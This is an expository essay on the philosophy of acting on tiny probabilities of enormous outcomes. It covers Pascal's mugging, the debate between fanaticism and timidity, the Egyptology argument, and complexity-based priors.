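# Acting on very small probabilities of extreme outcomes when there are no frequencies to go on

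## Tiny probabilities, enormous stakes and no frequencies

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and take the option with the largest total. For insurance or road safety, the method works well enough that few people object to it. Problems arise when scenarios are very improbable, enormously consequential and unlike anything on record. In these cases, the size of the stakes can outweigh every ordinary consideration, and a person who follows the method may end up handing money to an obvious swindler. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept that result, and those who reject it disagree about which part of the method to change.

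### Probabilities with and without a count behind them

Francis's *Summary* of a philosophy paper on tiny probabilities gives the example of the risk that a pedestrian will be killed by a car on the way to the shops. This risk is small but familiar, and we can estimate it by dividing the official count of road deaths by the number of journeys recorded in surveys. The result is a frequency-based probability, meaning one estimated from how often something happened in many similar past cases. Car insurers use the same kind of count to estimate roughly how many customers will crash, without needing to know which ones.

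Suppose a stranger tells you that our world is a computer simulation, that he operates it, and that he will do you an enormous favour in return for a small payment. Nobody has a sample of worlds from which to work out what proportion are simulated, or a record of how often earlier operators kept their promises.

You can still hold a credence in his story. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and it need not rest on any observed frequency. *Interpretations of “probability”*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, explains the idea with a coin that has already landed but is still covered. "Heads with probability 50%" describes the ignorance of a person who has not looked, and it means that this person would bet on heads at even odds. In principle, the same test applies to the stranger's story. If you would refuse to pay one dollar for a ticket that pays a million dollars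 if his story is true, then your credence in it is below one in a million (assuming that every dollar matters equally to you). In practice, hardly anyone has experience of pricing such tickets, and a credence of one in a quadrillion is much further from experience.

Philosophers dispute where such numbers should come from. One old answer is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when you have no reason to favor any of them. It works for a prize behind one of three doors, where each door gets 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* shows how it fails elsewhere. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and you want the probability that the next cube's sides are shorter than half a foot. The answer is 1/2 if you spread your belief evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if you spread it over face areas,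 and 1/8 if you spread it over volumes. Ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer any of these answers. Some critics conclude that a person in complete ignorance should use a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, or assign none.

Assigning the stranger's story probability zero to escape the problem is a strong commitment. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, discuss regularity, the much-debated principle that only impossibilities get probability zero. One problem with the principle is that a radium atom might decay at exactly noon, even though the probability that it does is zero. Still, certainty that the stranger is lying seems to go beyond anyone's evidence, and most of the debate assumes that some positive credence remains.

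How much remains depends partly on the prior, which is the credence you give a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand. A tiny prior does not by itself make a claim unbelievable. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of flipping a coin twenty times and writing down the result. Beforehand, that exact sequence had a probability of about one in a million, but afterwards you readily believe it occurred because you watched it happen. The stranger's claim also has a tiny prior, but the only evidence he offers for it is his word.

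### Expected value, utility and the older puzzles

The expected value of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. Hájek and Jackson work through a bet on a fair coin that pays you $10 on heads and costs you $1 on tails:

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5

Declining the bet has an expected value of 0, so you should take it. This calculation values every dollar equally, but a second million usually matters less to its owner than the first. Economists therefore replace money with utility, a number for how much an outcome counts when the chooser weighs risks. Wilkinson (2022) points out in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that utility can be any increasing function of value, including one that flattens out towards a limit. In the mugging stories below, the victim's utility rises in proportion to the good at stake, so expected value and expected utility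 are equivalent.

An early extreme case for the method came from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who argued in his *Pensées* that reason requires us to wager on God. In the modern reconstruction that Hájek and Jackson follow, wagering on God has infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. Let p be your credence that God exists. The expected utility of wagering is then p × ∞ plus a finite term, which is infinite for any p above zero. Not wagering has finite expected utility, so wagering is better however small p is.

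Many of the standard objections to Pascal's wager concern the infinite reward. Other gods are possible, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and if they all offer infinite rewards, we can't compare the wagers by expected value. Pascal's reasoning also implies that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. The same holds for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of committing you to God. Several classical versions of expected utility theory exclude infinite utilities from the start.

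Yet the wager may not need an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal was addressing a finite number of people, so among those with any positive credence in God, someone has the lowest. Some finite reward is large enough to outweigh even that person's doubts. This repairs the wager, but it also lets anyone else with a far-fetched claim argue for it by positing a large enough reward.

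In 1713, Nicolaus Bernoulli noticed another problem that can arise with finite prizes. In the St Petersburg game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes it, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which exceeds any finite amount. Yet every possible prize is finite, and three players in four win $4 or less.

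### The two muggings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, described the finite version of the wager in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, three to the three to the three and so on, that many layers high, and the fourth arrow repeats the procedure on that result. You would surely give the threat only a tiny probability. Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. But 3↑↑↑↑3 multiplied by that fraction is still, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. Giving complicated hypotheses lower priors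 doesn't help much, because a number this size takes only a few symbols to write down.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than give the mugger the five dollars, but he posted the problem because he had no satisfactory answer. He was worried about a program built to calculate expected values and act on them. A person dismisses the mugger by instinct, but the program would lack that instinct unless somebody worked out what it consists of and built it in. He also explained why the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager is less secure here. Infinite rewards can arguably cancel one another because they are all the same size, but finite stakes cancel only if the opposing possibilities balance exactly. Otherwise the small difference left over is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 and determines the decision.

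In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, so the mugger offers to bring back 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal reasons that a man who might conceivably return 100 livres is much less likely to return 20,000. His credence falls as the promise grows, so he keeps his money.

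Then the mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, able to grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). Asked how likely it is that the mugger has the powers and will also keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The trap closes at this point, because Pascal has now named a figure that does not depend on the size of the promise. The rest is multiplication. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, which the two men agree to call 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1 util in expectation, an even trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

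(10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 utils

Pascal, who values each happy day equally and has no aversion to risk, can find no error in the calculation. He raises a doubt about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are finite, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, while Bostrom's offers what looks like an honest trade. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that a person who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail has nothing to fear from threats. Even if that reply works, the central difficulty remains, and Yudkowsky's own 2013 retelling replaced the threat with an offer to save lives. He also thought the reward in Bostrom's version, 10¹⁸ happy days, was too small, because he would put the chance that a random person has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. At that credence, the reward is not worth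 the wallet. But a mugger who learns of the lower figure can raise his offer enough to make the trade seem worthwhile, unless the credence falls again in response.

The problem arises even without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson ask the reader to pick a random person from a stadium crowd. There is a tiny chance that this person would reward you enormously for giving them your wallet, which seems to be a reason to offer it without being asked. There is also some chance that they would punish you for it with many days of misery. Everything you might do carries possibilities like these, and once you count them, it is hard to see what they add up to.

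### A name that spread

People soon began using "Pascal's mugging" more loosely. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complained that they used the phrase for the feeling of being mugged when somebody presents a charitable appeal with very high stakes, whether or not the probability was supposed to be low. He wrote that this made him regret inventing the term. His complaint is fair as a point of logic, because high stakes do not show that a probability is small. Nobody needs a new decision theory to take seriously a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe that would kill billions of people.

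Appeals to humanity's future can still be made into real muggings. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint instead of a wallet. The mugger uses no magic, relying instead on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act affects it. The probability here really is tiny, so the case belongs with the other two.

### Fanaticism and timidity

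The general question behind the stories is whether even a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than any certain good. Philosophers call the answer "yes, always" fanaticism, which is a technical label, not an insult. Wilkinson defines it as the thesis that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that getting V with that probability (and nothing otherwise) is better than getting v for sure. In Hájek and Jackson's example, the sure thing is saving 1,000 lives from malaria, and the gamble has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If fanaticism is true, some finite number of lives makes the gamble better. By expected value, any number above 10 million is enough. A 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion lives counts for as much as saving 100,000 lives with certainty.

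Fanaticism implies that for each fixed probability, some reward is big enough to make the gamble worth taking. This does not mean that anyone must pay a particular mugger. If your credence in the mugger's promises shrinks as fast as the promises grow, no promise may ever be big enough.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same thesis recklessness and contrast it with an opposite thesis, timidity. A theory is timid if, however strictly one defines "slight", there are cases where no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in probability. For example, if a drop of 0.1% counts as slight, a timid theory implies that there is some number of happy years, and some probability of getting them, such that no longer life, even one of a trillion trillion years, would be a better prospect if its probability were 0.1% lower.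 They show that anyone who rejects both theses must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

If we rank options by expected value, the choice between the two theses depends on whether value has an upper limit. If it has none, then for any probability p, however small, some payoff is worth more than 1/p times the sure thing, and a chance p of that payoff has the higher expected value. If there is a limit, payoffs near it can hardly improve, so even a slight drop in probability lowers expected value by more than any larger prize could raise it.

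### Where the sum can change

Anyone who wants to justify keeping the wallet has to change at least one part of Bostrom's calculation, most obviously the probability. Pascal breaks even on the final offer at a credence of 1 in 10¹⁸, so any lower credence would justify refusing, provided that he has a reason for it and can keep lowering it as the mugger raises the offer. He might also treat his "one in 10 quadrillion" as a rough guess that is probably too high, and lower it before calculating the expected value.

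Another possibility is to keep the credence the same and cap the value of the reward. If no number of happy days is worth as much as 10¹⁶ utils, then a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of getting the days the mugger promises is never worth the wallet.

Pascal could instead accept both numbers and reject the rule that combines them. He might ignore every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, which would remove the Seventh Dimension from the calculation and leave only the loss of the wallet. Or he might adopt a rule that allows him to take a long shot but doesn't require it.

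Finally, one can question the assumption that Pascal's belief is a single number. Suppose he will tell the mugger only that his credence lies between zero and one in a quadrillion. The expected surplus of the deal then lies between a loss of 1 util and a gain of 999, so he needs a further rule to decide whether to hand over the wallet.

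## The case for following expected value all the way

Some philosophers think that Pascal's sum needs no repair. Wilkinson has argued for this at length, using a case with no mugger in it.

### Dyson's Wager

You have $2,000 to give to charity. One charity distributes bednets in countries where malaria is endemic, and your money would certainly prevent one death. Another does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, our distant descendants could use positronium to run minds that live blissful lives, and could do so forever. There is a tiny probability that the research would succeed only with your donation, and would then lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson calls this choice Dyson's Wager, because the physicist Freeman Dyson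 first suggested computing with positronium.

The research has the higher expected value however small its chance of success. This holds even at the odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ that Wilkinson considers, where choosing the research almost certainly means letting someone die for nothing. It also holds if the bednets would save a billion people. The payoff doesn't have to be infinite, because a large enough finite number of blissful lives would also outweigh the one death.

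Wilkinson finds this as counterintuitive as most people do. The few philosophers who accept such verdicts have mostly done so because expected value implies them, but a critic can reply that the verdicts are absurd, so expected value is the wrong rule. Wilkinson therefore argues for fanaticism from weaker premises, which someone who rejects expected value might still accept. The arguments assume that an outcome is as good as the total value of all the lives in it, with no upper limit, although Wilkinson thinks versions of them work on many other views of value.

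### The devil's tickets

In Beckstead and Thomas's argument, you are on your deathbed, and God has given you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years, which works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After an hour, you have accepted 50,000 swaps.

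| Swaps accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

You die that night, as you could have predicted. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an overview of the debate, Kosonen points out that you could have stopped at ten billion years with a better than 99% chance of getting them. But it is hard to say why you should have stopped there, when the next swap offered a hundred billion years for a further 0.1% drop in probability. Each swap multiplies your expected number of happy years by 9.99, so if every happy year counts equally, a person who follows expected value takes every swap.

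The general argument does not use expected value. If you are not timid, then on some standard of what counts as a slight drop in probability, a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight drop. So for any sure payoff, there is a bigger payoff at a slightly lower probability that you rank above it, a still bigger one at a slightly lower probability again that you rank above that, and so on. A finite number of slight drops can lead from certainty to any positive probability. If your rankings are transitive, you therefore prefer the last prospect in the series, a minute chance of something vast, to the sure payoff. Since this holds for any sure payoff and any positive final probability, however small, you are reckless.

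The definition of timidity prevents the drops in probability from getting smaller and smaller and stalling above some threshold, as in Zeno's paradoxes. It requires a standard of closeness to count every probability in some interval around a given number as close to that number. Once the series gets near a threshold, then, one slight drop reaches it and another goes below it.

Every way of ranking uncertain prospects is therefore reckless, timid or non-transitive. Giving up expected value does not by itself avoid all three problems. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, for example, allows for risk aversion by transforming the probabilities. On this theory, a chance p of a payoff y (and otherwise nothing) is worth r(p) × u(y), where r represents the chooser's attitude to risk and u is utility. For a very cautious person, r(p) is very small when p is small, but it is still above zero, so if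 utility has no upper limit, some payoff makes the product as large as you like. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that this theory is reckless too.

Anyone who wants to avoid recklessness while keeping transitivity has to refuse one of the devil's swaps, or a similar trade in some other good. Wilkinson grants that this may be a minor drawback, since refusing one swap seems odd but has no other obvious disadvantage. Beckstead and Thomas try to make refusal look worse. In their example, a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that, if activated, it will save 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100 and 999 lives otherwise. That seems a clear improvement. She then offers a second modification, which raises the usual result to 100,000 lives but lowers the result in the rare failure to 998. After 1,000 modifications, each multiplying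 the usual result by ten and reducing the number saved in the rare failure by one, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. Compared with the original machine, this is a vastly greater payoff at a slightly lower probability. Anyone who is timid about this trade has to reject at least one of the modifications, although each offers an enormous gain at the risk of one additional death in a case a hundred times less likely than the machine's activation.

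### Scale and tiny differences

Wilkinson's next argument relies on a principle called Scale Independence. If one option is at least as good as another, it should remain so when you multiply all the values in both by the same positive number. For example, if saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving a thousand for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two thousand. The principle would be wrong for money, but here it applies to moral value, and on the total view the thousandth life saved adds as much as the first.

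Suppose a critic of fanaticism holds that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. The critic may still think that such a chance, with enough lives at stake, is better than saving one person for certain. If we multiply the number of lives in both options by 1,000, the sure thing becomes saving 1,000 people, while the long shot is still a one-in-a-million chance of saving some very large number. The critic then has to reverse the ranking, which violates Scale Independence.

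The critic can keep the principle by holding that the long shot is never better than a sure good, even one as small as curing one person's headache. But then any series of probabilities rising from one in a million to certainty, however small the steps, must contain two neighbouring probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than any benefit at the higher one, however trivial. Otherwise you could move from certainty down to one in a million by a series of improvements like the devil's, and the long shot would be better than the sure good after all. If the two probabilities are 0.300000 and 0.300001, then a 0.300000 chance of saving a number of lives ten billion digits long is no better than a 0.300001 chance of curing a headache.

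Wilkinson considers both results more absurd than fanaticism. The sensitivity to tiny differences would also make the view hard to use, since nobody can tell whether their credence is 0.300000 or 0.300001, and the rungs might be closer still. A critic can answer that fanatics are oversensitive too, because raising a probability from zero to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can change which option they prefer. Wilkinson replies that zero differs from every positive probability in kind, whereas the two rungs differ only in degree. Also, for a prize of any given size, a fanatic can usually ignore a low enough positive probability.

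Most critics would probably do better to reject Scale Independence. People who think utility approaches a limit openly violate it, and they consider a thousandfold increase in the stakes a good reason to be more cautious. Wilkinson's argument shows that critics need such a view, but not that the view is wrong.

### What happened in ancient Egypt

The Egyptology argument comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. If you judge outcomes by the average quality of all the lives ever lived, creating a new person is good only if their life would raise that average. The average depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, so prospective parents would have reason to study Egyptology. The total view, which adds up the quality of all lives, avoids this because the Egyptians add the same amount to every outcome you could bring about. Wilkinson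 argues that people who hold the total view but reject fanaticism face the problem again because of how they treat risk.

Beckstead and Thomas give a short version directed at timidity. You can create N lives with probability p, or n lives with probability q. N is a trillion times n, and p is more than a trillion times q, so the first option is clearly better. Now add another galaxy that you cannot influence, which will contain n lives in exactly the scenario that has probability p. Counting both galaxies, the first option gives N + n lives with probability p, and the second gives n lives with probability p + q. Choosing the first over the second is now one of the devil's swaps, with a huge increase in the payoff and a slight drop in its probability. A timid person will refuse some swap of this form. They then have to say, only because of a galaxy their choice does not affect, that creating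 a trillion times more lives at more than a trillion times the probability would be no better.

Wilkinson reaches a similar result without relying on slight drops in probability. His first premise is stochastic dominance, which says that an option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Very cautious people can accept this, because a dominant option is never the more dangerous choice. The second premise, a form of separability called Background Independence, implies that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome of two options doesn't change their ranking. The original complaint applies fully to critics who reject Background Independence, because what actually happened in ancient Egypt could then determine whether they should buy bednets.

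A critic who accepts both premises runs into trouble when the background is uncertain. The following example puts round numbers on a simple model from Kosonen. You can create one happy life for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of creating eleven and a 90% chance of creating none. There is also a distant planet that you cannot affect. It is empty if your gamble would pay off, and otherwise contains between one and ten happy lives, with a 9% probability for each number. The table below gives the chance that the total number of happy lives on the two planets reaches various levels.

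| Total happy lives | With the sure life | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 90% | 91% |
| At least 3 | 81% | 82% |
| At least 6 | 54% | 55% |
| At least 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble is one percentage point ahead at every level from two to eleven, so it stochastically dominates the sure life. A gamble with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success also dominates if the planet's possible populations run up to about a quadrillion, each with a probability just under one in a quadrillion. Someone who would refuse the gamble if only Earth existed must therefore prefer it once they take the planet into account. If we insist that the planet should make no difference, the gamble must have been better all along, which is what fanatics believe.

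Wilkinson's original argument uses uncertainty about ancient Egypt, which is unrelated to whether the gamble pays off. This version requires a probability distribution with very long tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve whose extremes thin out so slowly that it has no expected value. The spread must be at least the sure value divided by the gamble's probability. If the choice is between saving one life for sure and a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble, this means thinking it as likely as not that the value of Egyptian history differs from your best guess by more than the value of a quadrillion lives.

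Nobody is that uncertain about Egypt, and Wilkinson concedes that a person may know enough history to rule out the troublesome distributions, which makes this version of the objection less severe. Those distributions may be harder to rule out when the uncertainty is about how many planets in the universe are inhabited. The argument still shows that critics of fanaticism are committed to letting ignorance about Egypt settle their charitable giving in some possible cases. It is less clear how much this should worry a critic who will never be in such a case.

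### What you would think after the excavation

The Indology argument replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley Civilization, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and which archaeologists know less about. If your uncertainty about how well its people lived has the troublesome shape, stochastic dominance requires you to prefer the gamble. You could instead spend years digging until you knew exactly how much value that civilization contained.

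Whatever figure you found, you would then be choosing between the gamble and the sure thing with the same known amount added to both. By Background Independence, adding that amount doesn't change their ranking, so as a critic of fanaticism you would conclude that the gamble is no better. You know this before you start digging, yet until you finish, you have to keep saying that the gamble is better. Wilkinson regards this as the worst of the critic's problems.

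Kosonen illustrates the underlying principle with an umbrella. Suppose the forecast is for either heavy rain or burning sun. You would be glad of the umbrella in the rain and indifferent to it in the sun. It would be odd to prefer leaving it behind, since you already know you would not regret bringing it in either case. The principle is a problem for both sides, because fanatics also violate it in games with infinitely many possible prizes. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, has since defended the Egyptology argument against objections by the philosophers Russell and Goodsell.

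### Being only partly convinced

A person who finds these arguments interesting but inconclusive might give fanaticism a credence of, say, 5% and carry on as before. Beckstead and Thomas show that this may not be possible. Some philosophers think we should treat uncertainty about what is valuable in the same way as uncertainty about facts, by maximizing expected utility. Suppose that you do this, and that every theory of value you take seriously also ranks options by expected utility. Suppose too that you go along with those theories whenever they all agree that one option is at least as good as another, and strictly prefer it if one of them ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your own utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

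u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If one of the theories is reckless, its utility function has no upper limit. Because every weight is positive, your own function has no upper limit either, provided that the theories agree that larger payoffs are better. You are then reckless too, however small the weight on that theory. Beckstead and Thomas point out that one could take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty in this way, and act instead on the theory one finds most credible. They do not treat it as a proof that everybody should be reckless.

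### Averages over the long run

An older and more familiar defence of expected value is that maximizing it gives good results if you follow the policy for long enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this as one of two main kinds of argument for maximizing expected utility (the other derives the rule from conditions on rational preference).

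In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson considers a $50 donation that will either cure one person of blindness for certain or have a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101. The long shot has the higher expected value, at 1.01 cures against 1, but a cautious donor might still refuse it. If v is the number of people cured and the donor's utility is the natural logarithm of v + 1, the sure cure has a utility of about 0.69 and the long shot an expected utility of about 0.05. But suppose the donor will face the same choice 10,000 times and has to settle on a policy. Always taking the sure cure then has a utility of 9.21, while always taking the long shot has an expected utility of 9.22. By the law of large numbers, the average result of a gamble gets closer to its expected value over many independent repetitions, which removes most of the risk that made the donor cautious.

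At very small probabilities, nobody lives long enough to benefit from repeating the bet. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise. If he met such a mugger every day for 70 years and paid each time, his chance of ever receiving anything would be about one in 400 billion, so his average return would almost certainly be zero. The devil's final ticket is worse still, because you can only lose it once. *On expected utility, part 1*, an essay on whether the rule makes sense, says that a person who passes up a certain rescue for an unlikely larger one will predictably lose.

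Repetition can even make matters worse. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives the example of a gambler who starts with £1 and values every pound equally. On each toss of a fair coin he can stake everything he has, receiving three times his stake on heads and nothing on tails. Each bet raises his expected wealth by half, so he always accepts. After 20 tosses he has about a one-in-a-million chance of holding almost £3.5 billion, and otherwise he has nothing. Together, these ordinary bets amount to a long shot much like the devil's.

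The philosopher Bradley Monton argues against fanaticism on the grounds that we only live once, so a policy that takes quadrillions of trials to succeed is no use to somebody who cares how their own life goes. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has force for choices about one's own life but thinks it is much weaker for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on countless people making separate decisions. If they all follow expected value and there are enough of them, even very unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed.

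This reply works only if the gambles succeed or fail independently of one another, and in Dyson's Wager they mostly do not. If the universe has the wrong structure for endless computation, the research is useless no matter how many people donate to it. Likewise, in the mugger's case, a million people who pay Operators of the Seventh Dimension will all lose their money if there is no Seventh Dimension. Adding more people does not average out a risk they all share. A defender of fanaticism therefore has to argue for the single gamble on its own merits, and the devil's tickets and the Egyptology argument are attempts to do this.

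### Answering the sense of absurdity

Many people think Pascal should obviously keep his wallet, and that any theory implying otherwise must be mistaken. Defenders of expected value cannot simply reply that his credence might fall as the promises grow, because Dyson's Wager involves a similar bargain with no suspicious stranger making promises.

Wilkinson's main answer is that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors who relied mainly on fingerprint evidence were as likely to convict when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Treating 1% as zero is a mistake, and Wilkinson suspects that our reaction to fanaticism comes from the same tendency to ignore small probabilities.

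Beckstead and Thomas, who do not endorse recklessness, offer two further reasons for doubting the reaction. We cannot really grasp payoffs that grow without limit, so we may fail to feel how much is at stake. We also find it hard to keep to the terms of a thought experiment. When a stranger offers quadrillions of happy days, we wonder whether he is tricking us or whether we are hallucinating. The stated probability already accounts for these doubts, but they may still influence our judgment. If the chances and payoffs were exactly as described, paying might be reasonable.

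These answers weaken the intuition without removing it. The studies show people neglecting risks of around 1%, which is far larger than 1 in 10¹⁶, and a person can admit the error about operations and still refuse to pay the mugger. The point about large numbers also applies to one of the defenders' arguments. The devil's later swaps seem attractive because ten times as many years sounds much better, but nobody can grasp the difference between 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ and 10⁴⁰⁰⁰¹ years. If we should distrust our intuitions about such quantities, we should also distrust our sense that each swap is worth making.

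This objection is weaker against the Egyptology and Indology arguments. Their premises concern consistency across choices and seem just as plausible when the numbers are small, as with the planet that has at most ten inhabitants. These arguments are therefore a bigger problem than the devil argument for someone who wants to keep the wallet.

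## Lowering the probability as the claimed stakes rise

The arguments for fanaticism take the probabilities as given. Many people think this is where Bostrom's Pascal went wrong, and that his credence of one in 10 quadrillion should have kept falling, faster than the promised rewards grew.

To justify such a steep fall in probability, he would need a reason that concerns the mugger's claim itself, not just his wish to keep the wallet. This proposal therefore differs from shrinking a rough estimate towards a prior to allow for errors in the estimate.

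### A bigger promise from the same stranger

People trust threats less as the threats become more extreme. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post said he would be worried if someone threatened to kill one person unless he paid $5,000. He would worry very slightly less about a threat to kill ten people and about ten times less about a threat to kill a thousand, and he would ignore a threat to kill a million. He inferred that beyond some point, credibility falls faster than the stakes rise.

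His credence has to fall very steeply to make a difference. If it dropped only tenfold between one victim and a thousand, the expected number of deaths would still rise a hundredfold. The fall also has to stay steep for every larger number a mugger can name.

Suspicion of liars cannot by itself justify lowering the probability enough for Pascal to keep his wallet. Suppose one in a million honest Operators of the Seventh Dimension would promise exactly a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) of happy days, and every liar would promise the same number. Hearing that promise then divides the odds of honesty by a million. A stronger tendency to lie could not reduce them further, because every liar already makes the promise. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion becomes about one in 10²², and a googolplex of happy days at those odds is still worth any wallet. To go lower, he must think that honest Operators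 hardly ever name such numbers or that beings with such powers hardly ever exist, and neither follows from the fact that liars exaggerate.

A reply in the same thread objected to the general idea that worse outcomes are less likely. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not assume this was improbable because it would kill so many people, since physical events do not become rarer when more people would die of them. The reply is right about natural dangers. Threats are different to the extent that people choose what to threaten, but that difference supports only the limited argument about liars.

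### Saving and killing in equal measure

Another quick reply is that the mugger might just as well do the opposite of what he promises. One commenter pointed out that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause a vast number of deaths in some world outside our simulation. Nobody avoids typing them, because nothing links the keystrokes to those deaths more than to saving the same number of lives. The two possibilities offset each other, and perhaps the same is true of paying the mugger.

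Unlike the keyboard, the mugger has made a promise. People keep their word more often than chance would predict, so his promise seems to be at least slight evidence that paying would help. Some commenters disputed this, arguing that a being from outside the simulation might not behave as people do, and that a human who opens with an outrageous lie deserves no trust. But these points only weaken the evidence, and even weak evidence would upset the balance, which has to be exact.

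In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument that saving 3↑↑↑3 people and killing them have exactly equal priors. For the two possibilities to cancel out, the mugger would still have to be as likely to say "save" when he means to kill as when he means to save, to an absurd number of decimal places. If the remaining difference happens to favour refusing, the victim keeps his five dollars, but his decision still depends entirely on a guess about strangers with magical powers.

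### Charging for every bit

A more principled way to set priors is to treat simpler hypotheses as more likely. To make this exact, we can write each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the world it describes, and measure the program's length in bits (zeros and ones). If the shortest such program has K bits, the complexity penalty sets the prior at about 2⁻ᴷ. Each additional bit halves the prior, so 20 more bits make it about a million times smaller. Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, combines priors of this kind with evidence.

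The length of a story in English is a poor guide to K. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be far longer than one that simulated Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. The mugger's story would also take a longer program than its English wording suggests, because the program would have to specify the physics of the outer universe and the state of mind that led the mugger to make his offer.

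Suppose all of this takes 332 bits. The prior is then

2⁻³³² ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁰

A 332-bit program has a prior probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so if the mugger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, the expected number saved is about one. Yudkowsky expects the full program to be longer than 332 bits, and 20 more bits would reduce the expected number to about a millionth of a life. The complexity penalty can therefore plausibly offset the stakes of this offer.

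A penalty based on the length of the story fails when someone offers a googolplex of lives. To offset that number, the story would need to be on the order of a googol bits long, about 10²⁰ times the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a program that specifies a googolplex is only a few bits longer than one that specifies a googol, because it needs just one more exponentiation.

Credences have to add up to 1, but that does not force them to fall fast enough to offset the rising stakes. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, your credence that exactly N lives are at stake cannot be above 1/N for every N. But it can be above 1/N for infinitely many values of N if they are far enough apart, and very large numbers with short names are rare enough for this. A mugger is free to choose a googolplex, which takes very few bits to write down, even though almost every number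 near it takes about a googol bits.

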